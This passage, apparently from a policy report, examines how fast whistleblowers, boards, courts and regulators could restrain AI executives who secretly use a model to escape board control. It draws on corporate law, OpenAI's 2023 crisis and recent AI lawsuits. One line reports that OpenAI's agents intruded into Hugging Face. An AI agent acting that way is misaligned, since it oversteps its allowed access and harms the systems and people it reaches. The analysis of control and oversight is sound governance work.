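In the invented case, the engineer sends the warning on day 67 and the executives finish on day 75. Under the directive, an acknowledgement could arrive on day 74 and feedback around day 165. In California, the first monthly update could come on about day 97, and directors might not hear of the report until the next quarterly briefing. A conscientious company would choose to move much faster on an accusation this grave, but the deadlines don't require it to. They are more useful for showing when a recipient is ignoring a warning. Under the directive, for example,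 someone who reports to an authority and sees no appropriate action within these periods can go public and keep their legal protection. If the danger to the public is imminent, they don't have to wait.

SB 53's duty to brief officers and directors on a report does not cover any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing. This exception is sensible but limited. It frees the company from having to tell the accused but does not forbid anyone from telling them. It also applies only to the people the engineer accuses, so if the engineer names only the head of research and the chief executive is secretly involved, the company must still brief the chief executive.

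These provisions might not cover the engineer. California's older whistleblower protections still apply to other staff, but they protect people who report breaches of the law, and an engineer with worrying fragments of evidence may be unable to identify a breach.

### Why insiders wait

So far the engineer has needed only a week to decide whom to tell. People who know about serious misconduct often take longer, for understandable reasons.

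Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written in December 2025 by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually raise a concern informally first, generally more than once. Almost all then try an official channel before they approach reporters or legislators. This is one journalist's experience, not a survey, but people who like their colleagues and hope for an innocent explanation would probably act in this order. If the engineer spoke to a manager, waited two weeks, tried again, waited another two weeks and then used the internal channel until the first monthly update, about two months would pass before any outsider heard of the concern.

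Employees also have a financial reason to be careful about reporting misconduct. Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could lose valuable future payouts. The company's whistleblowing channel also ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaint. Anonymity may not help much if only six people know about a project, because executives can make a good guess at who reported it.

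Employees may also doubt that they are free to speak. According to Transformer, insiders complained in July 2024 that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said its policy had never barred such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting a book about working there.

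An engineer who has followed such disputes would be prudent to see a lawyer before reporting, which would take time. The same disputes could also lead someone to stop trusting the internal channels and go straight to the Attorney General, saving weeks.

An employee's protection depends partly on whom they tell. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee who talks to one may have to rely on the company's permission. Anthropic gave such permission, initially for eight weeks, when it agreed to METR's investigation of its incidents.

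A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a California court for a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. But the employee has to decide whether to report misconduct before knowing whether a judge would grant the order.

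## How quickly can a board restrain or remove a chief executive?

Suppose the engineer does report, and the warning reaches an outside director on day 67, eight days before the executives finish. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the board's direction, so the directors can cut off the chief executive's access to a model, or dismiss the chief executive, without permission from a judge or anyone else.

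### The legal minimum

Delaware law does little to slow a board down, since the statute requires no advance notice of a board meeting, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Companies usually set a notice period in their bylaws, often a day or two, and the bylaws also determine who may call a special meeting. If only the chair and the chief executive have that power, the other directors cannot call a special meeting themselves, which would be a serious problem if the two were working together. Directors can attend by phone or video, so nobody has to travel.

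Unless the company has adopted different rules, a meeting needs a majority of all the directors, and a majority of those who attend can decide. On a board of 11, six directors could meet and four of them could dismiss the chief executive. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the board or require more votes for a decision.

A chief executive who is also a director normally has a right to the same notice of board meetings as the other directors. Under the rules that follow Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, directors can waive notice, and attending counts as a waiver unless the director came to object. If the chief executive refuses to waive notice or attend, the other directors must wait out the notice period or risk a claim that the meeting was invalid. Even a day's warning might give the chief executive time to call friendly shareholders and start telling staff their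 side.

Boards and shareholders have other ways to act, some of them quicker.

| Route | Who must agree | Shortest realistic time | Weakness if the chief executive is the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board meeting | A majority of the directors present | A day or two, depending on the bylaws | A chief executive on the board gets notice |
| Board's written consent | Every director | Hours | The accused can refuse to sign |
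| Committee with delegated power | A majority of the members present | Hours to a day | The board must already have delegated the power |
| Shareholders' written consent, to remove directors | Holders of a majority of the votes | Hours, if one holder has them | The accused may be that holder |

A standing committee looks like the most useful option. A board could give three outside directors standing authority to suspend any executive's access to the company's models. Two of the three could form a quorum, and the chief executive would have no right to attend as a member or to block the vote. Few boards are likely to create such a committee while they still trust their chief executive, and it would be much less useful if they created it after losing that trust.

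A chief executive who controls a majority of the shareholder votes may be able to remove the other directors before they can act. Majority holders can generally remove directors without giving a reason. Unless the company's certificate of incorporation forbids it, they can do so by written consent, which means delivering signed consents without a meeting or prior notice. A controlling chief executive who learned on Monday of a board meeting on Tuesday could in principle remove the other directors by Monday night. The main exception is a board whose directors serve staggered terms, because shareholders then usually need a good reason to remove one.

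In an ordinary company, the board can dismiss a chief executive, but shareholders decide whether to remove that person from the board. A dismissed chief executive who is also a director may therefore keep attending and voting at board meetings.

Directors who act quickly against a chief executive still have to follow the rules on quorums and written consent. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the only director left on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary. A Delaware court held that one director out of three could not do this at a meeting, for lack of a quorum, or by signing a written consent alone. The same rule would invalidate an attempt by two directors on a seven-seat board to restrain or remove a chief executive, even if they meant well.

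### How often boards meet

Most boards meet far less often than the law allows. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index*, the boards of the large American companies in the S&P 500 met 7.1 times on average that year, down from 7.7 in 2024. About a third met five times or fewer. One board met only twice, and another met 28 times.

An average of 7.1 meetings a year is one every 51 days. If meetings were evenly spaced, the chance of one falling in the eight days between the engineer's warning and the end of the executives' plan would be about one in six. The chance of a scheduled meeting is lower, because the average includes special meetings. The average is for large public companies, and a frontier developer's board may meet more often, but the engineer probably still needs a director to call a special meeting.

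A director who receives the warning may first ask management whether it is true. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so a director who accepts a plausible denial from the chief executive runs little personal risk. The rule is sensible because boards oversee businesses they do not run, but it gives directors less reason to hurry.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

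OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and he was back within five days. The dispute was about Altman's candour and management, not about anyone using AI to escape the board's control. The dismissal is still the best-documented attempt by a frontier developer's board to remove its chief executive, partly because several of those involved testified in the spring of 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

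Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board did so. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he did not think it feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

The independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote them a 52-page memo, with screenshots mostly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and sent it using a form of disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

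According to Toner, as reported by Fortune (2024), the directors were seriously discussing dismissing Altman by October 2023. Toner had just co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she alleges that Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever, who voted with Toner a month later, had at one point supported asking her to leave. Four directors wanted Altman out. If OpenAI used Delaware's default quorum, that was the minimum needed to hold a valid meeting without Altman or the chair, Greg Brockman, so losing one of the four might have ended the attempt.

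The testimony in 2026 made the directors' reasons clearer. McCauley described resistance to oversight, repeated crises and doubts about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner testified that there was a pattern of behaviour rather than any single cause (Fortune, 2026). Murati gave a specific example, saying Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

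A pattern of conduct takes longer to establish than a single act and is harder to explain to employees in a short announcement. Directors who heard that a chief executive was preparing to entrench their power would probably face both problems.

The four directors moved quickly once they had decided. They signed a document on Thursday 16 November, according to The Verge Today (2026). *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives dates for most of what followed.

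On Friday 17 November, the board announced that it had dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. It also removed Brockman as chair. He had not been at the meeting, and he resigned as president the same day. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman said that no other member of the management team had known about the dismissal in advance.

By Saturday 18 November, news outlets were reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back. Sutskever recalled that the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

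On **Sunday 19 November**, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back, according to ifeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. The same day, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) gives a higher count of more than 700 out of 770. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from being destroyed.

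Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs on Wednesday, without seats on the board. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

The directors had as much legal authority on Tuesday as on Friday, since no court had overturned the dismissal and no shareholder had outvoted them. But if they had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have been in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned.

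Toner's testimony puts more of the responsibility on Murati. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail without realising that Murati's own position would decide the outcome. This resembles Singh's account of coups, in which officers join the side they expect to win. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. An early public statement of support from Murati, as interim chief executive, might have changed what the staff expected, but so many of them were angry that it might have achieved nothing.

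Sutskever told the lawyers that the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He had been considering removing Altman for a year, but most of that time was spent waiting for a majority. He did not check Murati's claims with several of the people named in the memo, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Acting in secret kept Altman from stopping the directors, but it also meant they could not test their evidence or find out what the staff and Microsoft would do.

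The episode is good evidence that directors will struggle to keep a dismissed chief executive out when employees don't know what the chief executive has done wrong and a rich partner offers them all jobs. Employees might react differently to proof that their chief executive was using a model to escape the board's control, but the directors might not have proof when they act, and the chief executive would give the staff another explanation. One episode can't establish the broader conclusion of Lostri and colleagues that AI companies cannot meaningfully regulate themselves through clever corporate structures.

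AI could also make a walkout matter less. In 2023, OpenAI could not operate without its researchers and engineers. If AI agents can do most of a company's work, either the board or the chief executive could survive a mass resignation more easily by controlling those agents.

### Who could prevail at OpenAI and Anthropic now

OpenAI has since converted to a for-profit company, completing the change in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company and can appoint and remove its directors under the terms of the conversion. If Altman were accused of misconduct, the company's outside directors could meet and vote to dismiss him, assuming the bylaws let them call the meeting. If they refused, the foundation could replace them with directors who would.

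This gives the engineer a second group of people to persuade, but that group may not judge the matter independently. Bret Taylor chaired both boards as of May 2026, according to ABC7 News. If the same people hear the same reassurances from the chief executive in both meetings, they will probably reach the same conclusion. The foundation's legal rights also would not stop employees from threatening to leave, as they did in 2023.

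OpenAI also has a board committee for safety and security, set up in 2024. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, doubted that a committee of directors could do much without independent staff below it. At that time, OpenAI's leadership appointed the internal group that advised on safety, and the board relied on that group and the team reporting to it for information. The chief executive could therefore influence what the directors heard about his own decisions.

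Caputo proposed protecting the group's members from dismissal and having the board approve their appointments. New internal safety teams might also help if they can reach the board without going through the chief executive. But a committee that mainly reviews models before their release would rarely examine a model that executives kept for their own use.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be independent of the company's financial success. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's filing to go public, the trustees may not directly hold company stock, and the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share that belongs to a company they hold together.

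If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were accused of misconduct, the directors elected by the trust could outvote the rest of the board. Amodei, a co-founder, holds part of the founders' share, but the founders could not easily use that share to remove those directors first. Under Delaware's default rule, when one class of shareholders elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. On paper, the trust's directors are therefore more secure than directors whom a controlling founder can remove at will.

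The trust's directors would still have to win support inside the company, possibly against several founders. The founders keep voting control until their number in the holding company has been below three for 90 days, so dismissing one founder would not end it. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date but can be amended, so a board planning to confront the founders would need to know who has to agree to an amendment. It is unclear whether the trustees would support the directors through a week like OpenAI's in 2023.

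### Working control after the vote

The struggle at OpenAI was over people, but a dismissed chief executive can also keep control of a company's systems. Procopio, a law firm that advises investors in start-ups, describes a chief executive who refuses to leave after a properly run vote and disputes the notice, the quorum and the minutes. The executive still has administrator access to the company's email, payroll and cloud storage. They also tell the bank that control of the company is in dispute, and the bank may freeze the accounts until it knows whose instructions to follow. A court can rule on who holds the office, but that usually takes months.

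At a frontier developer, the credentials that control the models and the computing power matter most. Revoking them might take minutes if an administrator is ready to follow the board's instructions, but it could take days if the directors first have to identify the administrators and persuade one of them. The directors would also need a contact at the cloud provider who recognises their authority. If AI agents run some of the systems, the directors need to know whose instructions those agents will follow.

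The directors should ideally arrange all of this before they vote, although each person they tell could warn the chief executive. A board could reduce that risk by making the arrangements long before it suspects anyone, when it could justify them without accusing the chief executive of anything. For example, it might require two administrators who do not report to the chief executive, and give the bank and the cloud provider a list of directors to call in a dispute.

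Directors can also restrain a chief executive without dismissing them. While outside lawyers investigate an accusation, the board could suspend the executive's access to the most capable models, order staff to preserve records and forbid any change to the company's governance. If the accusation proved false, the board could restore access the next day. Employees would not immediately have to choose between the board and a popular leader, which might make another revolt less likely. But the chief executive would still have the title and the staff's attention, and could use both to campaign against the directors.

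The strongest argument for reporting misconduct to the board is that, of the possible recipients, only the board is already inside the company with authority to act at once. Directors can act because they no longer trust the chief executive, while a regulator has to find a breach of a law it enforces. David Schizer, a former law school dean who testified as an expert for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Directors can also demand the company's records without a subpoena. OpenAI's board removed Altman within a day or so of the directors' signatures, although it failed to keep him out.

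In the engineer's case, the directors would have to restrain the executives without knowing whether the accusation was true. If the director who received the warning on day 67 called a meeting immediately, and the bylaws required two days' notice, the board could vote on day 69. If an administrator was ready to act, the executives would lose access that day, six days before they expected to finish. If the directors first spent three weeks verifying the accusation, they would vote on day 88, and the executives would have finished 13 days earlier.

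## How quickly can a court issue an emergency order?

If the director who hears the engineer's warning cannot persuade a majority of the board, a judge may still be able to restrain the executives. Judges can rule on an emergency request within two or three days. CBS got a ruling that quickly in 2018, and so did xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2026, but both lost. An applicant needs a particular kind of claim to win that quickly, and an insider's warning may not provide one.

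### What the applicant has to show

In federal court, the applicant files a complaint that sets out the claim, along with a motion for a temporary restraining order, a preliminary injunction or both. At this stage judges mostly rely on sworn statements and documents instead of live witnesses.

To get a TRO before the executives know about the case, the applicant must provide sworn facts, and Rule 65 requires the applicant's lawyer to certify in writing what they have done to notify the other side and why the judge should not insist on notice. In the engineer's case, there is a good reason not to give notice, since executives who heard about the application could delete records or bring their plans forward. But judges are wary of ruling after hearing only one side, particularly when the defendant is a large company whose lawyers could be in court within hours.

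A judge can extend the TRO's initial 14 days by up to 14 more for good cause. If the director files on day 69 and a judge restrains the executives the same day, the order would expire on day 83, but a three-week check of the accusation would not finish until day 88. With an extension, the order could last until day 97. However, the executives could ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice, so the director would have to be ready to defend it almost immediately.

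*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a dispute between Anthropic and the government, sets out the federal test for a preliminary injunction. The applicant must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Federal judges generally apply much the same test to a temporary restraining order (TRO), so an applicant with little time to prepare needs nearly as strong a case as one who has had weeks.

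The judge normally also requires a bond, which covers the defendants' losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. The bond can be very small, but an order that shut down a frontier model might cost its developer millions of dollars a day, and few individuals could post a bond that large.

Delaware's test for a TRO is easier in one respect. Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018), the applicant needs only a "colorable" claim, roughly one that isn't frivolous. An engineer's sworn account and a few internal messages might meet that standard. The applicant must still face imminent, irreparable harm and stand to suffer more without the order than the defendants would suffer under it. CBS failed on both points.

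### CBS against its controlling shareholder

In 2018, Shari Redstone controlled about 80 percent of the votes at CBS through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only about 10 percent of CBS's economic value. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which she also controlled. On Sunday 13 May, a committee of five independent CBS directors decided that the merger would be bad for the other shareholders. They feared she would respond by replacing directors and forcing the merger through.

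To stop her, the committee planned to ask the full board, at a meeting at 5 p.m. on Thursday, to approve an unusual dividend, paid in voting shares. It would cut Redstone's share of the votes from about 80 percent to 17 percent without reducing anyone's economic stake, and it would take effect only if the Delaware courts allowed it. The plan depended on Redstone leaving the board and the bylaws alone until Thursday evening, so on Monday CBS and the five directors sued and asked for a TRO to keep her from changing either before then.

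About two hours after they filed, the court scheduled a hearing for Wednesday at 2 p.m.

At about 1 p.m. on Wednesday, Redstone's side told the court that National Amusements had already changed the bylaws. Any dividend would now need approval from 90 percent of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. On CBS's board of 14, that meant 13 votes, and three directors were National Amusements' designees.

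Chancellor Andre Bouchard, the court's senior judge, held the hearing anyway. At the end, he signed the order the directors had asked for, as a stopgap to protect the court's power to decide the matter. On Thursday, before the board met, he refused the TRO and cancelled the stopgap order.

The court took three days to go from complaint to ruling, and it restrained a controlling shareholder for part of that time. Few regulators could move that quickly. But Redstone needed only two days to act, and she had learned from the directors' lawsuit exactly what they were trying to prevent.

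Bouchard accepted that the directors had a colorable claim, since CBS had told investors for years that an independent board would govern it. He also accepted that the new bylaw made their fears more than speculative. But he did not think the harm was irreparable, because the court could later strike down the bylaw, reverse an improper removal of directors or provide a remedy for an unfair merger. He wrote that litigation would be slow, expensive and messy, but that full relief would still be available.

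On the balance of hardship, Bouchard relied mostly on *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer*, a 2002 Delaware case. Directors had concealed from a controlling shareholder their plan to issue shares that would destroy his voting control. The court held that the shareholder was entitled to a chance to stop the directors, including by removing them. Other Delaware decisions suggest that a board may sometimes dilute a controller who is about to breach their duties, and Bouchard recognized that a board could hardly do this without some "breathing space". But nobody had found a case in which a court had restrained a controller in this way, and he thought doing so would require truly extraordinary circumstances.

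If the accused executives hold most of the votes, suing them may just prompt them to act before the court can. Applying without notice would reduce that risk, but a judge would still be reluctant, because of *Adlerstein*, to stop a majority holder from using their votes. The director would have a better chance against a hired chief executive with few shares, who has no comparable right to act first.

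Bouchard's reasoning on harm also suggests that the director should ask a judge to forbid steps that can't be reversed, such as deleting records or moving copies of a model out of the company. A court can cancel a bylaw months later, but it can't restore deleted records and may not be able to recover the copies. An application aimed at these steps would have a much stronger claim to irreparable harm than one aimed at voting rules. But it would be harder to prove, because the early stages of a plan may leave very little evidence, while a bylaw change leaves a signed document.

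### Fast trials and status quo orders in Delaware

A Delaware judge who refuses a temporary restraining order can still speed up the rest of the case. To get a faster schedule, the applicant must show a colorable claim and a sufficient possibility of irreparable harm, which the court does not regard as a high burden.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *The New York City Employees’ Retirement System v. Byrne* (2025), five of the city's pension funds tried to stop an $8 billion merger between Paramount and Skydance. Redstone was again the controlling shareholder, and she had approved the deal alone by written consent. The funds asked for a fast trial on 4 February 2025 and for a temporary restraining order (TRO) on 18 February. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled on both requests on 6 March.

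The funds had slowed their own case by at first suing only the members of a board committee. After a hearing on 3 March, they added the two companies and Redstone at McCormick's request, and the new defendants got a day to respond. McCormick told both sides to prepare for a trial early enough for her to rule before 7 April, a pace she called "break-neck" but "doable". As an example, she cited a 2019 case in which the court held a full trial and published its decision 28 days after the complaint.

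The judge refused the temporary restraining order because the companies had not set a date for completing the merger, so the harm was not imminent enough. Instead, she ordered the companies to warn the funds before completing it, ideally at least five business days ahead, so that the funds could request an order again.

An order of that kind might suit a judge who is not sure whether to believe the engineer. It could require the executives to give the director five business days' notice before changing the bylaws or the rules on who can use the most capable models. The order would be easier to grant because it would burden honest executives very little. Executives acting dishonestly could ignore it, but disobeying a judge would be clearer misconduct than anything the engineer has found so far.

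Delaware also has a special procedure for disputes over who holds office. Under section 225 of its corporation law, a shareholder, a director or an officer whose position is in dispute can ask the court to decide. According to *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case* (McNally, 2017), these cases can go to trial within 90 days of the complaint, or sooner if the circumstances justify it.

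McNally's example is a restaurant company, Roma, whose leaders appear to have used shares to keep their positions. Two large shareholders had bought just over half of Roma's stock and voted to remove two directors. Roma delayed issuing their share certificates, gave new stock to its officers in the meantime, and then argued that the two shareholders no longer had a majority. The trial was due 120 days after the complaint. The two directors conceded that they had lost their seats, which ended the case, but two months later they sued to get them back. In October 2017 the court revived the original case and ordered a prompt trial. It also confirmed that it could decide whether the new shares counted, even though the officers who held them were not parties to the case.

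For the engineer, 90 days is far too long, so a section 225 case is useful mainly at the start, when the court can issue a status quo order or the two sides can agree on one. Such an order typically limits whoever is in charge to the ordinary course of business, and may require them to warn the other side before issuing shares, selling major assets or changing the board.

Running the models is part of a frontier developer's ordinary course of business, so a standard order could leave the executives with the access they had been misusing. The director's lawyers would need to add terms about the models, such as a second person's approval for high-risk uses, a ban on changing who controls access, and a duty to preserve logs. Section 225 is better suited to a case in which the board has voted to dismiss a chief executive who refuses to leave. It would be the wrong procedure if nobody disputed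 that the chief executive held the job.

### AI companies in court

The recent AI cases are the best evidence of how long judges take in disputes involving frontier developers, although none of them involves leaders escaping their own company's control.

Anthropic obtained an injunction against the federal government in 17 days. The company had refused to let the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same afternoon, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk" and that military contractors could not do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

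Anthropic sued on 9 March and asked for both a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. The next day, Judge Rita Lin decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction, to give the government time to respond and herself a fuller record. The government answered on 17 March, and Anthropic replied on 20 March. Lin held a hearing on 24 March and granted the injunction on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100, but it did not take effect for another seven days.

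Anthropic therefore waited 24 days after filing its lawsuit, and 34 days after Trump's announcement, for a court order to take effect. In the meantime, several agencies moved to drop Claude, and the company reported delays to deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Lin's ruling held up in that court. On 27 August, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. But the government had also designated the company under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately, in a federal appeals court in Washington. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court sided with the government by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided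 by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so.

A quick order against one measure may leave executives free to use a similar one. For example, if a judge stopped them from changing the bylaws, they could still try to win over directors or issue new shares, unless the order covered those steps too.

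xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company sued on 27 July 2026 and asked for emergency relief on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. The judge refused a temporary restraining order two days later, on 31 July. The law had been enacted nearly three months earlier, and the judge took the company's delay as a sign that the harm was not immediate.

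The judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, again mainly because of the delay, without discussing whether xAI was likely to win. The company appealed the same day. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the law by 2 October. The block came 65 days after xAI asked for it.

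Directors who spend weeks verifying the engineer's warning will have better evidence, but the executives' lawyers will say that anyone who feared immediate harm would have acted sooner. CBS's directors faced the same argument, and Bouchard rejected it because they had sued the day after their committee reached its decision on the merger. A judge would probably also excuse time that passed while the executives were hiding what they were doing. A director who had strong evidence and did nothing for a month would find the delay harder to explain.

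Florida has asked for a much broader order. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer-protection laws. The case went to federal court, but by mid-September a judge had sent it back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction (Stan 2026, *“Stop calling it safe”: Florida seeks temporary injunction on OpenAI*). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and restrict what the company says about the product's safety.

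Florida's evidence includes incidents involving OpenAI's agents, among them their intrusion into Hugging Face. The motion also cites Altman's public support for slowing AI development, arguing that the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, more than two months after the request. Florida had waited more than three months after suing before it asked for the injunction, so a judge might ask the state the same question about urgency that xAI faced.

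Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was slower still. He filed it in 2024 and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

| Case | What the applicant wanted | Time from request to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS v. National Amusements (2018) | To stop a controlling shareholder from changing the board or bylaws | 2 days to a stopgap order, 3 days to the TRO ruling | TRO refused |
| New York City pension funds v. Byrne (2025) | To stop a merger | 16 days for the TRO, 30 days for the fast trial | TRO refused, fast trial granted |
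| Anthropic v. Department of War (2026) | To block a government ban | 17 days, plus 7 before it took effect | Injunction granted |
| X.AI v. Ellison (2026) | To block a state law | 2 days for the TRO, 37 days for the injunction | Both refused, but an appeals court later blocked the law |
| Florida v. OpenAI (2026) | To restrict model development and ChatGPT | More than 2 months | No ruling apparent by early December |
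| Musk v. OpenAI (2024–2026) | A final judgment against OpenAI's restructuring | At least 16 months | Rejected as too late |

The six cases in the table were chosen for their relevance, so they can't establish that courts normally refuse fast applications. Each refusal also had a specific reason. Bouchard thought he could repair the harm later, McCormick thought the harm was too far off, and the judge in Minnesota thought the company had waited too long.

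### Why some cases move quickly

Anthropic's claim was unusually simple to present for a dispute with the government. The company was the direct victim, so it could bring the case itself. Most of the evidence was in social media posts and signed letters, and the government left many of the facts uncontested. At the hearing, its lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Lin could identify three government actions and forbid officials from carrying them out. The officials' duty was also clear, because the Constitution prohibits them from punishing people for their speech.

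A case that lacks any of these advantages is likely to move more slowly. Standing can take time to argue even when it seems obvious. Minnesota argued that xAI lacked standing to challenge the law, although the company said the law applied to it. A case based on years of conduct takes longer than one based on a letter, because the judge or jury must hear witnesses and decide whom to believe. Musk's trial, for example, was partly about what OpenAI's founders had intended a decade earlier.

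Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail, which is easier for some acts than others. An order not to change the bylaws before Thursday is easy to write, obey and check. Florida's request for "independent safety guardrails" would leave a judge to decide which guardrails are good enough and who counts as independent. An order telling executives not to entrench themselves would be worse, because they could argue that almost anything they did was normal management.

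The engineer could more easily point to a breached legal duty in a Delaware court than with most regulators. Directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty, which means they must put its interests ahead of their own. Executives who secretly used the company's model to make themselves impossible to dismiss would very probably breach that duty, even if they broke no AI law. But the duty is owed to the company and its shareholders, which limits who can enforce it.

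### Who could go to court on the engineer's warning

An employee usually can't bring the main claim. The engineer could sue over retaliation, but that would protect the engineer's job without restraining the executives' use of the model.

Some engineers also own stock and could sue as shareholders, though unexercised options would probably not be enough. These engineers would still need money for lawyers, and the company might accuse them of taking confidential documents.

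The engineer would be more useful as a witness, and could write a sworn statement in an afternoon, perhaps attaching a few messages or logs they can legally share. That would give the judge first-hand evidence before anyone finishes an investigation.

**A shareholder** can sue to protect their own rights, such as the right to vote. To sue over harm to the company, Delaware law requires them first to ask the board to sue, or to explain in detail why asking would be futile. If most of the directors are independent of the accused executives, a judge will expect the shareholder to have let the board decide. Shareholders can also demand certain company records, but they must give the company five business days to respond before asking a court to enforce the demand. That wait would use up most of the eight days between the engineer's warning and the end of the executives' plan, and a company that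 resists can drag out the dispute for months.

An attorney general can sue without owning shares or having suffered a personal injury. Attorneys general also supervise charities, so they could have a stronger claim at OpenAI, which a nonprofit still governs, than at an ordinary business. They have experienced lawyers and can put the engineer's statement before a judge within a day or two if they choose to. Their difficulty is finding a law that fits. Florida had to use consumer protection law, which is well suited to false claims about a product but not to a power struggle inside a company. An attorney general might also reasonably want to investigate before accusing a major company's leaders, which would delay the response until the investigation was finished.

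**A director** is the best placed of the four. Delaware law gives directors broad access to company records for purposes connected with their role, so a director can check the engineer's account against emails, access logs and draft bylaws. Like CBS's committee, a director can swear to what they find. They can also bring a section 225 case themselves. But a lone director who owns no shares generally cannot sue on the company's behalf. To do that, they would need the board's backing, authority as part of a committee, or a shareholder willing to be the plaintiff.

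If most directors oppose the executives, the board can act without a court order. Courts matter most when the directors are divided, when a controlling shareholder could remove them, or when staff don't know whose instructions to follow.

The director would therefore do best to have the plaintiff, the engineer's sworn statement and a short list of acts to prohibit ready before filing anything. If that takes two days and the director files in Delaware on day 69, the judge could sign a stopgap order on day 71 and rule on the TRO on day 72 under the CBS timetable, three days before the executives finish. Under Anthropic's timetable, the order would come on day 86 and take effect on day 93.

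## How long do regulators' investigations and interim orders take?

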